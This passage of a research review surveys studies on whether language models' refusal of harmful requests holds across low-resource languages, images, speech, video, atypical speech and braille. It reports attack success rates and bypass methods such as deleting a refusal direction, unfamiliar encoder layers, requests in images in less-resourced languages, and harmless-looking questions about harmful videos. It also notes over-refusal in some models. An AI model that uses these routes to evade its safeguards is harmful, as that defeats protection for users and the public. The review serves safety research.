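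In 2023, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 7.94% of plain Swahili prompts from MultiJail, and to 83.49% when a jailbreak instruction was attached. Marx and Dunaiski mistakenly use the higher figure as their baseline when they describe a steep fall in harmful answers since then. The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of Zulu requests in 2023, and no model in Marx and Dunaiski's study exceeded 17.4%, although the prompts were different.

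The results were different for conversations. The researchers also took 55 conversations from a dataset of 537 in which people had got harmful material out of a model over several messages. They sent machine translations of these scripts to all seven models. They then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves, adapting to the replies, with three of the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok). The table gives the average percentage of conversations that produced harmful content.

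| Language | Translated script, seven models | Human tester, three models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 |

In English, the rates for the scripts ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Refusal can hardly carry over to Zulu in conversations where models already fail to refuse in English.

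Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether an attack succeeds, because human speakers raised the attack success rates in Xhosa and Zulu by about 12 and 13 points. But the rate in English, where no translation was needed, rose by 15 points. The human testers could improvise, which wasn't possible in the scripted attacks, and they faced a different set of models. Their skill clearly mattered as well, since individual success rates in Zulu ranged from 29% to 79%. Better translation may have helped, but this comparison can't show how much.

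The low rates for the Xhosa and Zulu scripts are not good evidence of caution either. The models gave more irrelevant and garbled answers in those two languages, so their apparent safety probably came partly from failing to respond coherently.

Developers publish some multilingual results in system cards, which report how a new model performed in testing. According to *Section 8*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of single harmful requests and refused only 0.06% of harmless ones. Results differed minimally between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model was weaker on requests about illegal and controlled substances, failing on more than a quarter of them.

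None of those seven languages is low-resource by MultiJail's definition. Arabic, Hindi and Korean are in its middle group, where even GPT-4 in 2023 had an unsafe rate of only about 4%. The result is therefore good news for several hundred million Hindi speakers, but it is little evidence about Zulu or languages with even less text. Newer models are also not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models".

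### English training that changed other languages

Scores from commercial models can't show whether refusal carried over from English, because the safety data is secret and the services may have multilingual filters. Researchers who train a model themselves can find out by using only English safety data.

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested whether training models in English to avoid toxic language also works in other languages. They trained several models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to prefer the non-toxic one. Then they gave the models the openings of toxic passages in 17 languages and had them continue each one 25 times. Before training, mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the prompts. After training, it did so for 3.9%.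 For Llama 3 8B, the figure fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, although its pretraining was mostly in English.

They also worked out why the training carried over. Each layer of a language model contains a block that works a little like a lookup table. It holds many pairs of vectors, each with a key k and a value v. The block compares the incoming activation x with every key, and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match:

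output = σ(k₁·x)v₁ + σ(k₂·x)v₂ + … + σ(kₙ·x)vₙ

The function σ turns the match between x and a key into a weight on that key's value. Each value makes the model more likely to produce particular words. Li and colleagues found values that promoted toxic words in several languages at once, and the corresponding keys responded to toxic prompts in many languages. Training in English weakened these responses, so the model became less toxic in every language where it relied on them.

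In mGPT, the effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. It was stronger in languages where the model was good at matching a sentence with its English translation, which suggests that English training carries over more when a model represents the two languages similarly.

This is evidence for the optimistic hypothesis, but two things limit it. All 17 languages are supported by a commercial toxicity detector, so they all have far more data than Bashkir or Hmong. Avoiding toxic language is also easier to transfer than refusal. Toxic text has a recognisable vocabulary, but a harmful request, such as how to poison someone, can be worded politely, so a model has to work out what the request is for in order to refuse it.

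### How researchers find a refusal direction

Researchers compute the refusal direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They have to choose which layer and which word of the prompt to compare, because every layer has its own activations at every word.

Wang and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in each language. To make sure that the harmful prompts really triggered refusal, they gave each one a score based on P, the probability that the model's answer begins with a typical word of refusal, such as "Sorry":

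refusal score = ln(P / (1 − P))

The score is zero when P is 50% and about 2.2 when P is 90%. They discarded harmful prompts with negative scores. Then they computed a candidate direction for every layer at each of the last few prompt positions. They deleted each candidate in turn and kept the one whose deletion lowered the refusal score most. They rejected candidates whose deletion changed the model's overall behaviour too much, since a badly damaged model might also stop refusing.

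For the final test, they used 572 other harmful prompts in each language. They translated the answers into English and used a classifier called WildGuard to label each one as a refusal or not.

Deleting a direction shows whether refusal depends on it. Adding it shows whether it is enough to cause refusal:

x′ = x + αr̂

Here α sets how strongly the direction is added, and adding it at a single layer is enough. When Wang and colleagues added the English direction to Google's Gemma 2 9B, compliance with harmful requests fell to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%.

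They had computed directions only from languages in which the models already refused reliably. Ivanova also computed them from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model complied with after each direction was removed.

| Direction deleted | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
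| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Deleting the English direction removed nearly all refusals in every language, including the few the model gave in Bashkir and Tajik. Deleting the Bashkir direction barely affected refusals in English and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, the opposite of what should happen if that direction controlled refusal.

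The raw numbers for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are hard to read because compliance was so high to begin with. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each deletion used up, where c is the compliance rate as a fraction:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

A score of 1 means every remaining refusal disappeared, and 0 means no change. The English direction scores about 0.8 on Bashkir prompts, while the Tajik direction scores 0 on Tajik prompts. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably controls refusal in any language. That conclusion seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction scores about 0.3 on English prompts and 0.6 on Belarusian ones.

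This partial failure isn't surprising. If a model hardly ever refuses in Tajik, its activations on harmful Tajik prompts contain little refusal to measure. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was closest to the English one at a later layer than the experiment used, and the Tajik direction at an earlier layer. So the model has some refusal signal in these languages, but at layers other than the one used in the experiment.

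### Recognising harm

Wang and colleagues blame the failures in weaker languages on poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which researchers can measure. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from prompts of its own kind and b its average distance from the other kind. The silhouette score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

In Qwen2.5-14B, the average score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. An English prompt was roughly 55% further from prompts of the other kind than from prompts of its own kind, while a Bashkir prompt was only roughly 5% further. The model complied far more often in the three languages with the lowest scores.

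Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues found a higher silhouette score for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful prompts in German and with most of them in Yoruba. They suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts formed a tight cluster that was still poorly separated from the harmless ones, which can produce a moderate score. If that is right, the score can't be used to predict how safe a model will be in a new language.

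Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from a different experiment. They computed the average difference in activations between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that got through. Adding this difference to the activations of refused prompts let 20% to 70% of those prompts through. Subtracting it from the activations of prompts that had got through made the model refuse nearly all of them. So the model could still refuse those requests, and a fairly simple shift in its activations was enough to make it do so.

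### Which hypothesis fits which models?

Mismatched generalisation, the idea that a model's abilities extend to inputs its safety training doesn't cover, correctly predicted the behaviour of models from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 could answer in Zulu and Hmong but mostly didn't refuse harmful requests in them. Llama 2 gained little from safety examples in low-resource languages, even when it had as many of them as in English, because it didn't understand the languages well enough. The usual explanation, that safety training left those languages out, therefore explains less than it seems to.

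Evidence from newer and more capable models suggests that refusal depends on a request's meaning rather than its language, at least for single, plainly worded requests. Claude Mythos Preview was about equally safe in seven languages, and Qwen3.5-27B was as safe in translation as in English, though multilingual safety data could explain both results. Repeating Shen and colleagues' English-only training on a current model, and testing it in Hausa and Igbo, would show how much of the improvement comes from transfer.

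The pessimistic hypothesis still describes many models that people can download and run, such as Gemma 2 9B in Yoruba and Qwen2.5-14B in Bashkir and Tajik. Even the much more recent Olmo-3.1-32B became less safe in translation.

Across these studies, the danger seems greatest when a model understands a language moderately well, as GPT-4 did Zulu. GPT-4 understood so little Guarani that it usually produced nothing useful.

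## Does refusal carry over from text to images, speech and video?

Recent models refuse harmful requests in English about as often in visual or spoken form as in text. Refusal carries over less well when the request is in a language with less training data, or when the harmful content is in the picture rather than the words.

### Why an encoder can weaken refusal

Safety training adjusts how a language model responds to vectors, and nearly all the vectors used in that training represent written words. An encoder converts a photograph into vectors of the same format, but these need not resemble the vectors for any word. They may fall in a region of the model's input space that safety training never covered, even though training on captioned pictures taught the model to respond to inputs there. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, across regions of the input space instead of languages.

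Connecting the encoder can also damage refusal directly. Developers usually keep training the language model on pictures paired with questions and helpful answers, which changes some of the weights that safety training had set. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) studied this process in Meta's Llama 2 Chat 7B. The average attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, even with safe training data, while the model's general helpfulness hardly changed. As this training went on, the model also became less likely to refuse harmful typed requests.

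Other models of that period still refused harmful text but failed to refuse harmful images. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested three models on the same toxic content as text and as pictures. With pornographic content, Qwen-VL-Chat's language model responded safely to 73.0% of the texts before it had an image encoder and 70.6% afterwards, but to only 4.2% of the pictures. The paper attributes the gap to a mismatch between the activations for pictures and text, which kept the layers that trigger refusal from processing a picture's meaning as they did a text's. This fits the idea of unfamiliar vectors. Erosion can't explain the gap, because the model's safety on text barely declined.

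Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, made the vectors unfamiliar on purpose. An image encoder is a stack of layers, each of which refines the output of the one before. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, has an encoder with 24 layers, and its developers trained the language model on the output of the next-to-last one. The researchers took the output of other layers instead:

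answer = LM(P(eₗ), t)

Here eₗ is the output of encoder layer l, P is a small network that converts it into the language model's format, and t is the typed request. Each attack paired a harmful request with a harmless picture. The table gives, as percentages, the attack success rate for three sets of requests and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

| Encoder layers used | AdvBench requests | Red-team requests | Small custom set | Accuracy on picture questions |
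|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (1–8) | 83.3 | 53.8 | 75.4 | 24.8 |
| Middle (9–16) | 53.5 | 49.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| Late (17–24) | 51.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 74.1 |

The language model, the picture and the typed request stayed the same, so only the unfamiliar vectors can explain the differences. But the early layers probably look worse than they were, because the automatic classifier counted an answer as unsafe even if the model only agreed to help and gave no instructions. A separate model that scored the answers for human preference also rated the early layers better than the late ones. The middle layers provide stronger evidence, because LLaVA-1.5 sometimes responded to their vectors with coherent harmful instructions that it refused to give with its normal setup. Extra safety training on vectors from the affected layers lowered all nine rates, which also suggests that the unfamiliar vectors were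 responsible.

Products don't normally switch encoder layers, so this shows what unfamiliar vectors can do rather than how often they do it.

### The effect of a blank image

Adding a blank image to a request can change how often a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

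For each setting they calculated a refusal threshold, using a method psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A lower c means the model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless.

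Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones when they came as text alone, which gives c = −½ (1.29 − 0.25) = −0.52. With the blank image, it refused 96.8% of the harmful requests and 74.1% of the harmless ones, and c fell to −½ (1.85 + 0.65) = −1.25. A test that used only harmful requests would make the model look slightly safer with the image and would miss the much larger rise in refusals of harmless requests.

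The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. The newest Qwen model tested, Qwen3.8-27B, showed no clear shift.

Photographs had much the same effect as the blank image, but ordinary text of the same length mostly did not. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* offers a partial explanation. Part of a model's activation reflects only that the input includes an image, and this part can line up with the refusal direction whether or not the image is harmful. To correct for this, the researchers measured the effect of randomly coloured images and subtracted it.

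The blank-image result contradicts *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had concluded a month earlier from ten models that refusal depends mainly on the typed question and not on the image. But the two studies partly agree. In both, what the picture showed made little difference when the typed request was openly harmful. Li and colleagues' own figures for Qwen3-VL-2B also show refusals of harmful requests rising from 85.6% to 95.6% with a blank image, so the presence of an image clearly can matter.

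### Requests written inside an image

Somebody can also put the whole request into the image. In *Beyond Words* (2025), Derner and Batistič took English prompts from a public set of harmful requests and had software translate them into six other languages. They used three samples of 140 prompts and gave each prompt to three models in four forms:

- typed text
- typed text with a jailbreak instruction
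- an image showing the request as a line of black type on a white background
- the same image with the jailbreak instruction

The table gives the average attack success rate for the two forms without the jailbreak instruction, as percentages.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini, text | GPT-4.1 mini, image | Llama 4 Scout, text | Llama 4 Scout, image | Qwen2-VL-72B, text | Qwen2-VL-72B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
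| English | 1 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Spanish | 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| French | 1 | 13 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| German | 2 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Czech | 1 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 22 |
| Valencian | 1 | 32 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Slovenian | 2 | 21 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 29 |

Averaged over the three models, the rate for English was 4.7% as text and 4.0% as an image. For Slovenian it was 5.3% as text and 24% as an image. Changing only the language or only the modality made almost no difference, but changing both raised the rate about fivefold. Llama 4 Scout's rate for typed English is oddly high, but the other two models show the same pattern. This is probably the section's most relevant result for signing, because a request in ASL also changes both the language and the modality.

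The researchers did not test why the two changes reinforce each other. Perhaps English in an image triggers refusal almost as reliably as typed English because the models read it easily, while Slovenian in an image gives them a weaker signal to refuse. The researchers also did not check whether the models had read each image correctly. Misreading could produce useless answers, but it is unlikely to explain the increase in harmful ones.

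The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. GPT-4.1 mini did worse in German than in Czech when the request was an image, although German has far more data. Slovenian is also far better resourced than a sign language, with a standard written form, newspapers and a Wikipedia. All seven languages in the test use the Latin alphabet.

Adding the jailbreak instruction to the image raised the attack success rate against Llama 4 Scout in six of the seven languages, but lowered it against GPT-4.1 mini in six. Derner and Batistič suggest that an obvious jailbreak may sometimes make a model respond more cautiously.

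### English requests to newer models

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared more modalities and more recent models in *MUSE*. They took 200 harmful goals from two English test sets and delivered each one as typed text, an image of the text, synthetic speech, and a video combining the image with the speech. The table gives the percentage of single requests that each model refused. Where video has two figures, the first is for sound and picture in one file and the second is for separate tracks.

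| Model | Text | Image | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 96 | not supported | not supported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 96 | 95 | 92 / 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 94 | 93 | 91 / 90 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97 | 97 | 95 | 94 / 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99 | 96 | 99 | 92 / 94 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 71 | not tested | not tested |

Refusal carried over almost completely. None of GPT-4o's valid answers to the images fully complied with the request, so even its 71% is less alarming than it looks.

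Repeatedly rewording a request was a much bigger threat than changing its modality. When another model kept rewriting the typed request to try to make it work, Gemini 3 Flash fully complied with 67% of the goals and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 46%. Switching modalities from one message to the next during longer attacks did not reliably help the attacker in any of 24 comparisons.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used trickier prompts, written by professional testers. Some put harmful text inside an image, while others paired a harmful image with a neutral caption or a harmless image with harmful text. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 27% with images and 26% with text alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate between 19% and 20% in both cases. The previous Claude model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a rate below 3% in both, so similar rates with and without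 images don't mean a model has become safer.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since these tests. The tests also used only English, in which Derner and Batistič found that images had almost no effect on average.

### The same request, typed and spoken

Speech is closer to signing than text is, because it unfolds over time, varies from person to person and carries information in its delivery as well as its words.

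*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and Chinese on the same harmful requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background noise. Every open model and GPT-4o's audio version refused more than 91% of plain requests, and moving to speech made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, with 82.5% of requests refused in English text and 92.1% in clean speech.

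However, the speech in this test was unusually easy to understand. The researchers ran every synthetic recording through speech recognition software and discarded it if the software got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 6.8% of the clips in Indian English and 9.2% of those in African English. The filter makes it easier to attribute a failure to safety training rather than misheard speech, but it also removes some of the speech a model would be most likely to misunderstand.

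Models are supposed to refuse to repeat or save sensitive details such as account numbers and passwords, but this refusal did not carry over from text to speech. Gemini 3 Pro leaked such details in 23.9% of cases when the request was typed, 77.7% when it was in clean speech and 81.2% when the speech was varied. A good refusal rate for openly harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that other rules a model learned from text will carry over.

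An earlier study, *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025), covered more languages and accents and found that spoken requests generally succeeded more often than typed ones. English was an exception, with an average success rate of 2.02% for speech and 2.38% for text. The researchers suspect that the models had too little safety training with audio, but that alone would not explain why speech did not raise the success rate in English. As with Derner and Batistič's images, the new modality weakened refusal mainly outside English.

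The review *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that in multilingual and multi-accent tests, prompts spoken in non-native accents got more harmful answers than prompts in native ones. The non-native accents were computer-generated, so results might differ for real speakers.

Poor comprehension could produce some of these failures. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested this with spoken requests that switch languages partway through. Switching lowered refusal rates even in several models that did very well on multilingual reasoning tests, so the researchers blame safety training rather than comprehension. All five languages tested (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish) have plenty of training data, and the researchers expect larger failures in languages with less.

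*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) accounted for comprehension in its scores. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to spoken prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to typed ones. Neither difference was large.

### When a model notices a danger but doesn't act on it

*VoxSafeBench* also contains requests that are fine from most people but not from the person speaking. In one, a child's voice asks how to drill holes in a wall. GPT-4o's audio version answered every child directly, without mentioning adult supervision. Gemini 3 Pro took account of the child's voice in 39.5% of cases. When the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" after the transcript, the best text models responded appropriately to 92.5% of the same requests.

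The strongest models could usually identify the speaker as a child when asked, but they didn't use that information when answering the question about the drill. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this the "speech grounding gap".

There is a similar gap with images. Li and colleagues paired each harmful image with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. The request didn't mention the danger, so a model had to recognise it in the image to refuse correctly. They also tested images that contained harmful text. The table gives the refusal rates for four of their ten models.

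| Model | Harmful picture | Harmful text inside an image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4 | 61.7 |

All ten models refused more often when the harm was in written words. The researchers found 48 to 130 units in the models, less than 0.01% of the total, that played a large part in refusing harmful text. Disabling them cut refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with pictures found at most nine units per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect.

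This suggests that the models learned a compact mechanism for refusing text, which an image can trigger if it contains readable words. What they learned about harmful scenes seems more diffuse. It isn't clear whether models would treat signing more like text in an image or more like a scene. Signing is language, but a model that can't understand it will see only a person moving their hands.

### Harmful videos with harmless questions

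*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem in video. It tested six open models, each with about seven to nine billion parameters, on 5,020 harmful videos from three public test sets. The models saw only eight evenly spaced frames of each video. Every video came with an openly harmful question and a harmless-looking one on the same topic, and the researchers asked each question with and without the video. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each answer as harmful, safe or a refusal.

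The table gives the averages over the six models, as percentages. The text-only averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual models.

| What the model received | Harmful answer | Refusal | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question, no video | 14.2 | 77.0 | 8.8 |
| Harmless-looking question, no video | 12.4 | 41.5 | 46.2 |
| Harmful question and harmful video | 35.8 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
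| Harmless-looking question and harmful video | 48.3 | 14.2 | 37.4 |

The main result is in the last row. The models gave harmful answers to 48.33% of the harmless-looking questions about harmful videos, compared with 35.84% when the question itself was harmful. Openly harmful wording evidently made harmful answers less likely. Five of the six models followed this pattern. The exception, MiniCPM-V-4.5, gave harmful answers to 64.2% of the harmful questions and 55.2% of the harmless-looking ones.

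The typed question was the same in the first and third rows, but adding a video on the same topic more than doubled the rate of harmful answers. Refusal became less likely, even though showing the danger in both the words and the video might be expected to make it more likely.

(The high refusal rate in the second row is odd for harmless-looking questions. Many of them probably refer to a video that the model never received, and the judge may have counted "I can't see a video" as a refusal.)

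### Did the models understand the videos?

Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested whether the models gave harmful answers because they missed the danger in the videos. They asked the models to describe each video's setting, any visible weapon, any physical contact and the number of people in a fixed format. Average accuracy was about 91%, but the most accurate models were not consistently safer. InternVL3.5-8B scored 95.5% and still gave harmful answers to 49.1% of the harmless-looking questions.

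A model can get those details right without understanding why a video is dangerous. For example, it might correctly report that a clip shows one person indoors with no weapon, but miss the danger of the chemicals that person is mixing. The researchers also tested whether the models recognised the harmful intent of 300 videos. About 90% of the answers at least partly matched the reference explanation.

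This makes it unlikely that most of the failures occurred because the models couldn't see what was in the videos, although counting partial matches may overstate how much they understood. A test of understanding also directs a model's attention to the video. As with the child's voice, a model may identify a danger when asked about it but still not take it into account when answering something else.

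In the third part of the study, the researchers used separate safety data to compute a refusal direction in each model's internal activations, much as in the experiments across languages. They then measured how far each input moved the activations along that direction. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-looking question scored lower than an openly harmful text question. The video and question together scored higher than the question alone in four models, so the video produced some refusal signal there, but lower in the two Qwen models.

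These scores may not reliably measure the tendency to refuse. Adding the video to a harmful question raised InternVL3.5-8B's average refusal score from 3.7 to 30.2 but lowered its refusal rate from 82.7% to 53.1%. Visual input may have pushed the activations along the refusal direction regardless of what the video showed, as images did in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*.

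Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *HiddenDetect* with a different measure, comparing the activations at each layer with words typical of refusal, such as "sorry". When a jailbreak used a generated image, the refusal signal was weaker and peaked later than in a text-only jailbreak. Attacks with later peaks were more likely to succeed. They suggest that a model has to combine the picture with the text before it can recognise the request, which leaves fewer layers in which to act on it.

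### An instruction to look at the video first

If the models could recognise the danger but weren't using that knowledge, telling them to use it should help. Zhang, Fu and colleagues told the models to examine both the video and the question and to base their decision on what the video showed. On 2,510 of the harmful videos with harmless-looking questions, this instruction cut average attack success from 48.33% to 0.80%, with no further training. Adding eight worked examples cut it to 0.09%.

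This result is weaker evidence than it appears that the models already had the knowledge. The instruction also told them to treat a request as harmful if there was any realistic chance of harm, and to refuse whenever they were unsure. All eight examples ended in a refusal. A model could have scored perfectly by refusing everything without looking at the video, and with the examples in place, InternVideo2.5-8B did refuse all 2,510 requests.

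Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the best counterexample to blanket refusal as an explanation. With the instruction alone, it refused only 36.8% of the requests and gave safe answers to another 62.9%. It may have followed another part of the instruction, which banned step-by-step guidance on risky topics.

The researchers didn't test the instruction on harmless videos, so nobody knows how many ordinary questions it would block. They also didn't test the advice to look at the video separately from the order to refuse when unsure, so it's unclear which one produced the effect.

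*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested harmless inputs as well as risky ones. It took directions from the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B when they refused harmful text, then added those directions while the models processed risky combinations of image and text that they had failed to refuse. Many of the directions made refusal much more likely, and in the layers most involved in refusal they affected risky inputs more than harmless ones. The mechanism that refuses text can therefore work on images too, at least in these two models, but images often don't trigger it.

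## What is known about braille, atypical speech, symbol boards and other rare channels?

Almost nobody has tested whether models refuse harmful requests in these channels. Some older models broke their rules when people wrote in braille characters, but there seems to be no published test of refusal with dysarthric speech or the speech of deaf people. For picture symbols and tactile signing, even tests of whether models understand the input are hard to find.

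### Decoding and translation

Braille is a way of writing English or another language, so a program can turn it back into ordinary text. If E converts a text x into braille and D is the decoder, then ideally:

D(E(x)) = x

The chatbot then receives exactly what the user would have typed, and its refusals and text filters work as usual. The same is true of other encodings, such as Base64.

ASL has no such decoder because it isn't a way of writing English. A translator has to choose among several acceptable English sentences and may leave out something the signer expressed.

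Atypical speech is closer to braille in this respect, because a person with slurred speech is still speaking English. Every recording therefore has a correct transcript, even if software can't produce it. Symbol boards are harder to classify because each picture usually has a written label, but a row of labels is rarely a complete sentence. Tactile signing is an encoding of English when it spells English words into someone's hand, but it requires translation when the signer is using ASL.

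### Speech that software struggles to recognise

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. Cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) can cause it, and it affects about 170 in every 100,000 people, according to Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. Many deaf people also speak in ways that software struggles to recognise.

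Speech usually reaches a chatbot through a recogniser that turns it into text, although some multimodal models take in the sound directly. A person or software can also repeat the words more clearly for the system. DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026), in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, had a trained researcher repeat deaf people's commands to Amazon's Alexa. Commercial software can do this too, but each participant would have had to spend hours training it.

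The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software gets wrong, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it adds, and N is the number the person said. Good systems have word error rates below 5% on typical speech. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on dysarthric speech in September 2025. The table gives the word error rates of four of them, as percentages.

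| Service | Mild dysarthria | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |

These figures come from only eight speakers, four of them with severe dysarthria. The general multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini, got no advantage from their knowledge of language on severe dysarthria. GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages. Telling it to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate on severe dysarthria to 52.9%, mainly by preventing these switches.

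At a word error rate of 18%, a ten-word request would be transcribed correctly only about 14% of the time if errors were independent (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14). The true share is probably higher, because errors cluster in the hardest recordings. Some errors also matter much more than others. Alsayegh and Masood point out that writing "medication" for "medicine" counts the same as writing "medication" for "celebration". *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) concludes that word error rate alone can't show whether a recogniser is useful to someone with a speech disorder.

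*Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people. The average error rate was 52.6% for the deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and 5.0% for the hearing speakers. It was 70.2% for people who communicate mainly in sign language, so talking to a chatbot is a poor substitute for signing to it for this group.

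Training on suitable recordings greatly reduces recognition errors. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 systems on a larger collection of recordings, mostly from people with Parkinson's disease. The best had an error rate of 13.4%. Extra training on dysarthric speech cut another model's rate from 13.9% to 6.7%, even for speakers not in the training data. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) adapted a small recogniser to each of 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, using about five minutes of recordings per person. The median error rate fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, which is still too high for reliable conversation.

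Speech recognition has improved more slowly for dysarthric speech than for typical speech. According to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025), between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and by a factor of five for other speech.

Moure and colleagues also found that Google's Gemma 4 12B refused 2.4% of their requests to transcribe recordings. When they added clinical details about the speaker to the prompt, it refused about 24% of the time, and 52% of the time when the recording was a command for a digital assistant. The model apparently treated the recorded command as a request for it to carry out, and replied that it couldn't. This is a kind of over-refusal, but we can infer little from it about how the model would respond to a harmful request in the same voice.

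Safety tests with speech have tended to leave these speakers out. *VoxSafeBench*, for example, filtered out hard-to-recognise recordings, which would exclude much of the speech described here. The nearest evidence concerns accents and emotion. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that models gave more harmful answers to the same words when the speaker expressed certain emotions. Nobody seems to have checked whether dysarthria or a deaf accent also affects safety.

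### Braille as text and in photographs

Some blind people and many deafblind people read braille. When they type on a braille keyboard, screen-reading software normally converts the input to ordinary text before a chatbot receives it. The chatbot has to read braille itself only if someone sends it braille characters or a photograph of a braille page.

English braille comes in two forms. Grade 1 mostly spells words letter by letter. Grade 2, which most books use, adds contractions whose meaning depends on context. For example, the letter c on its own means "can".

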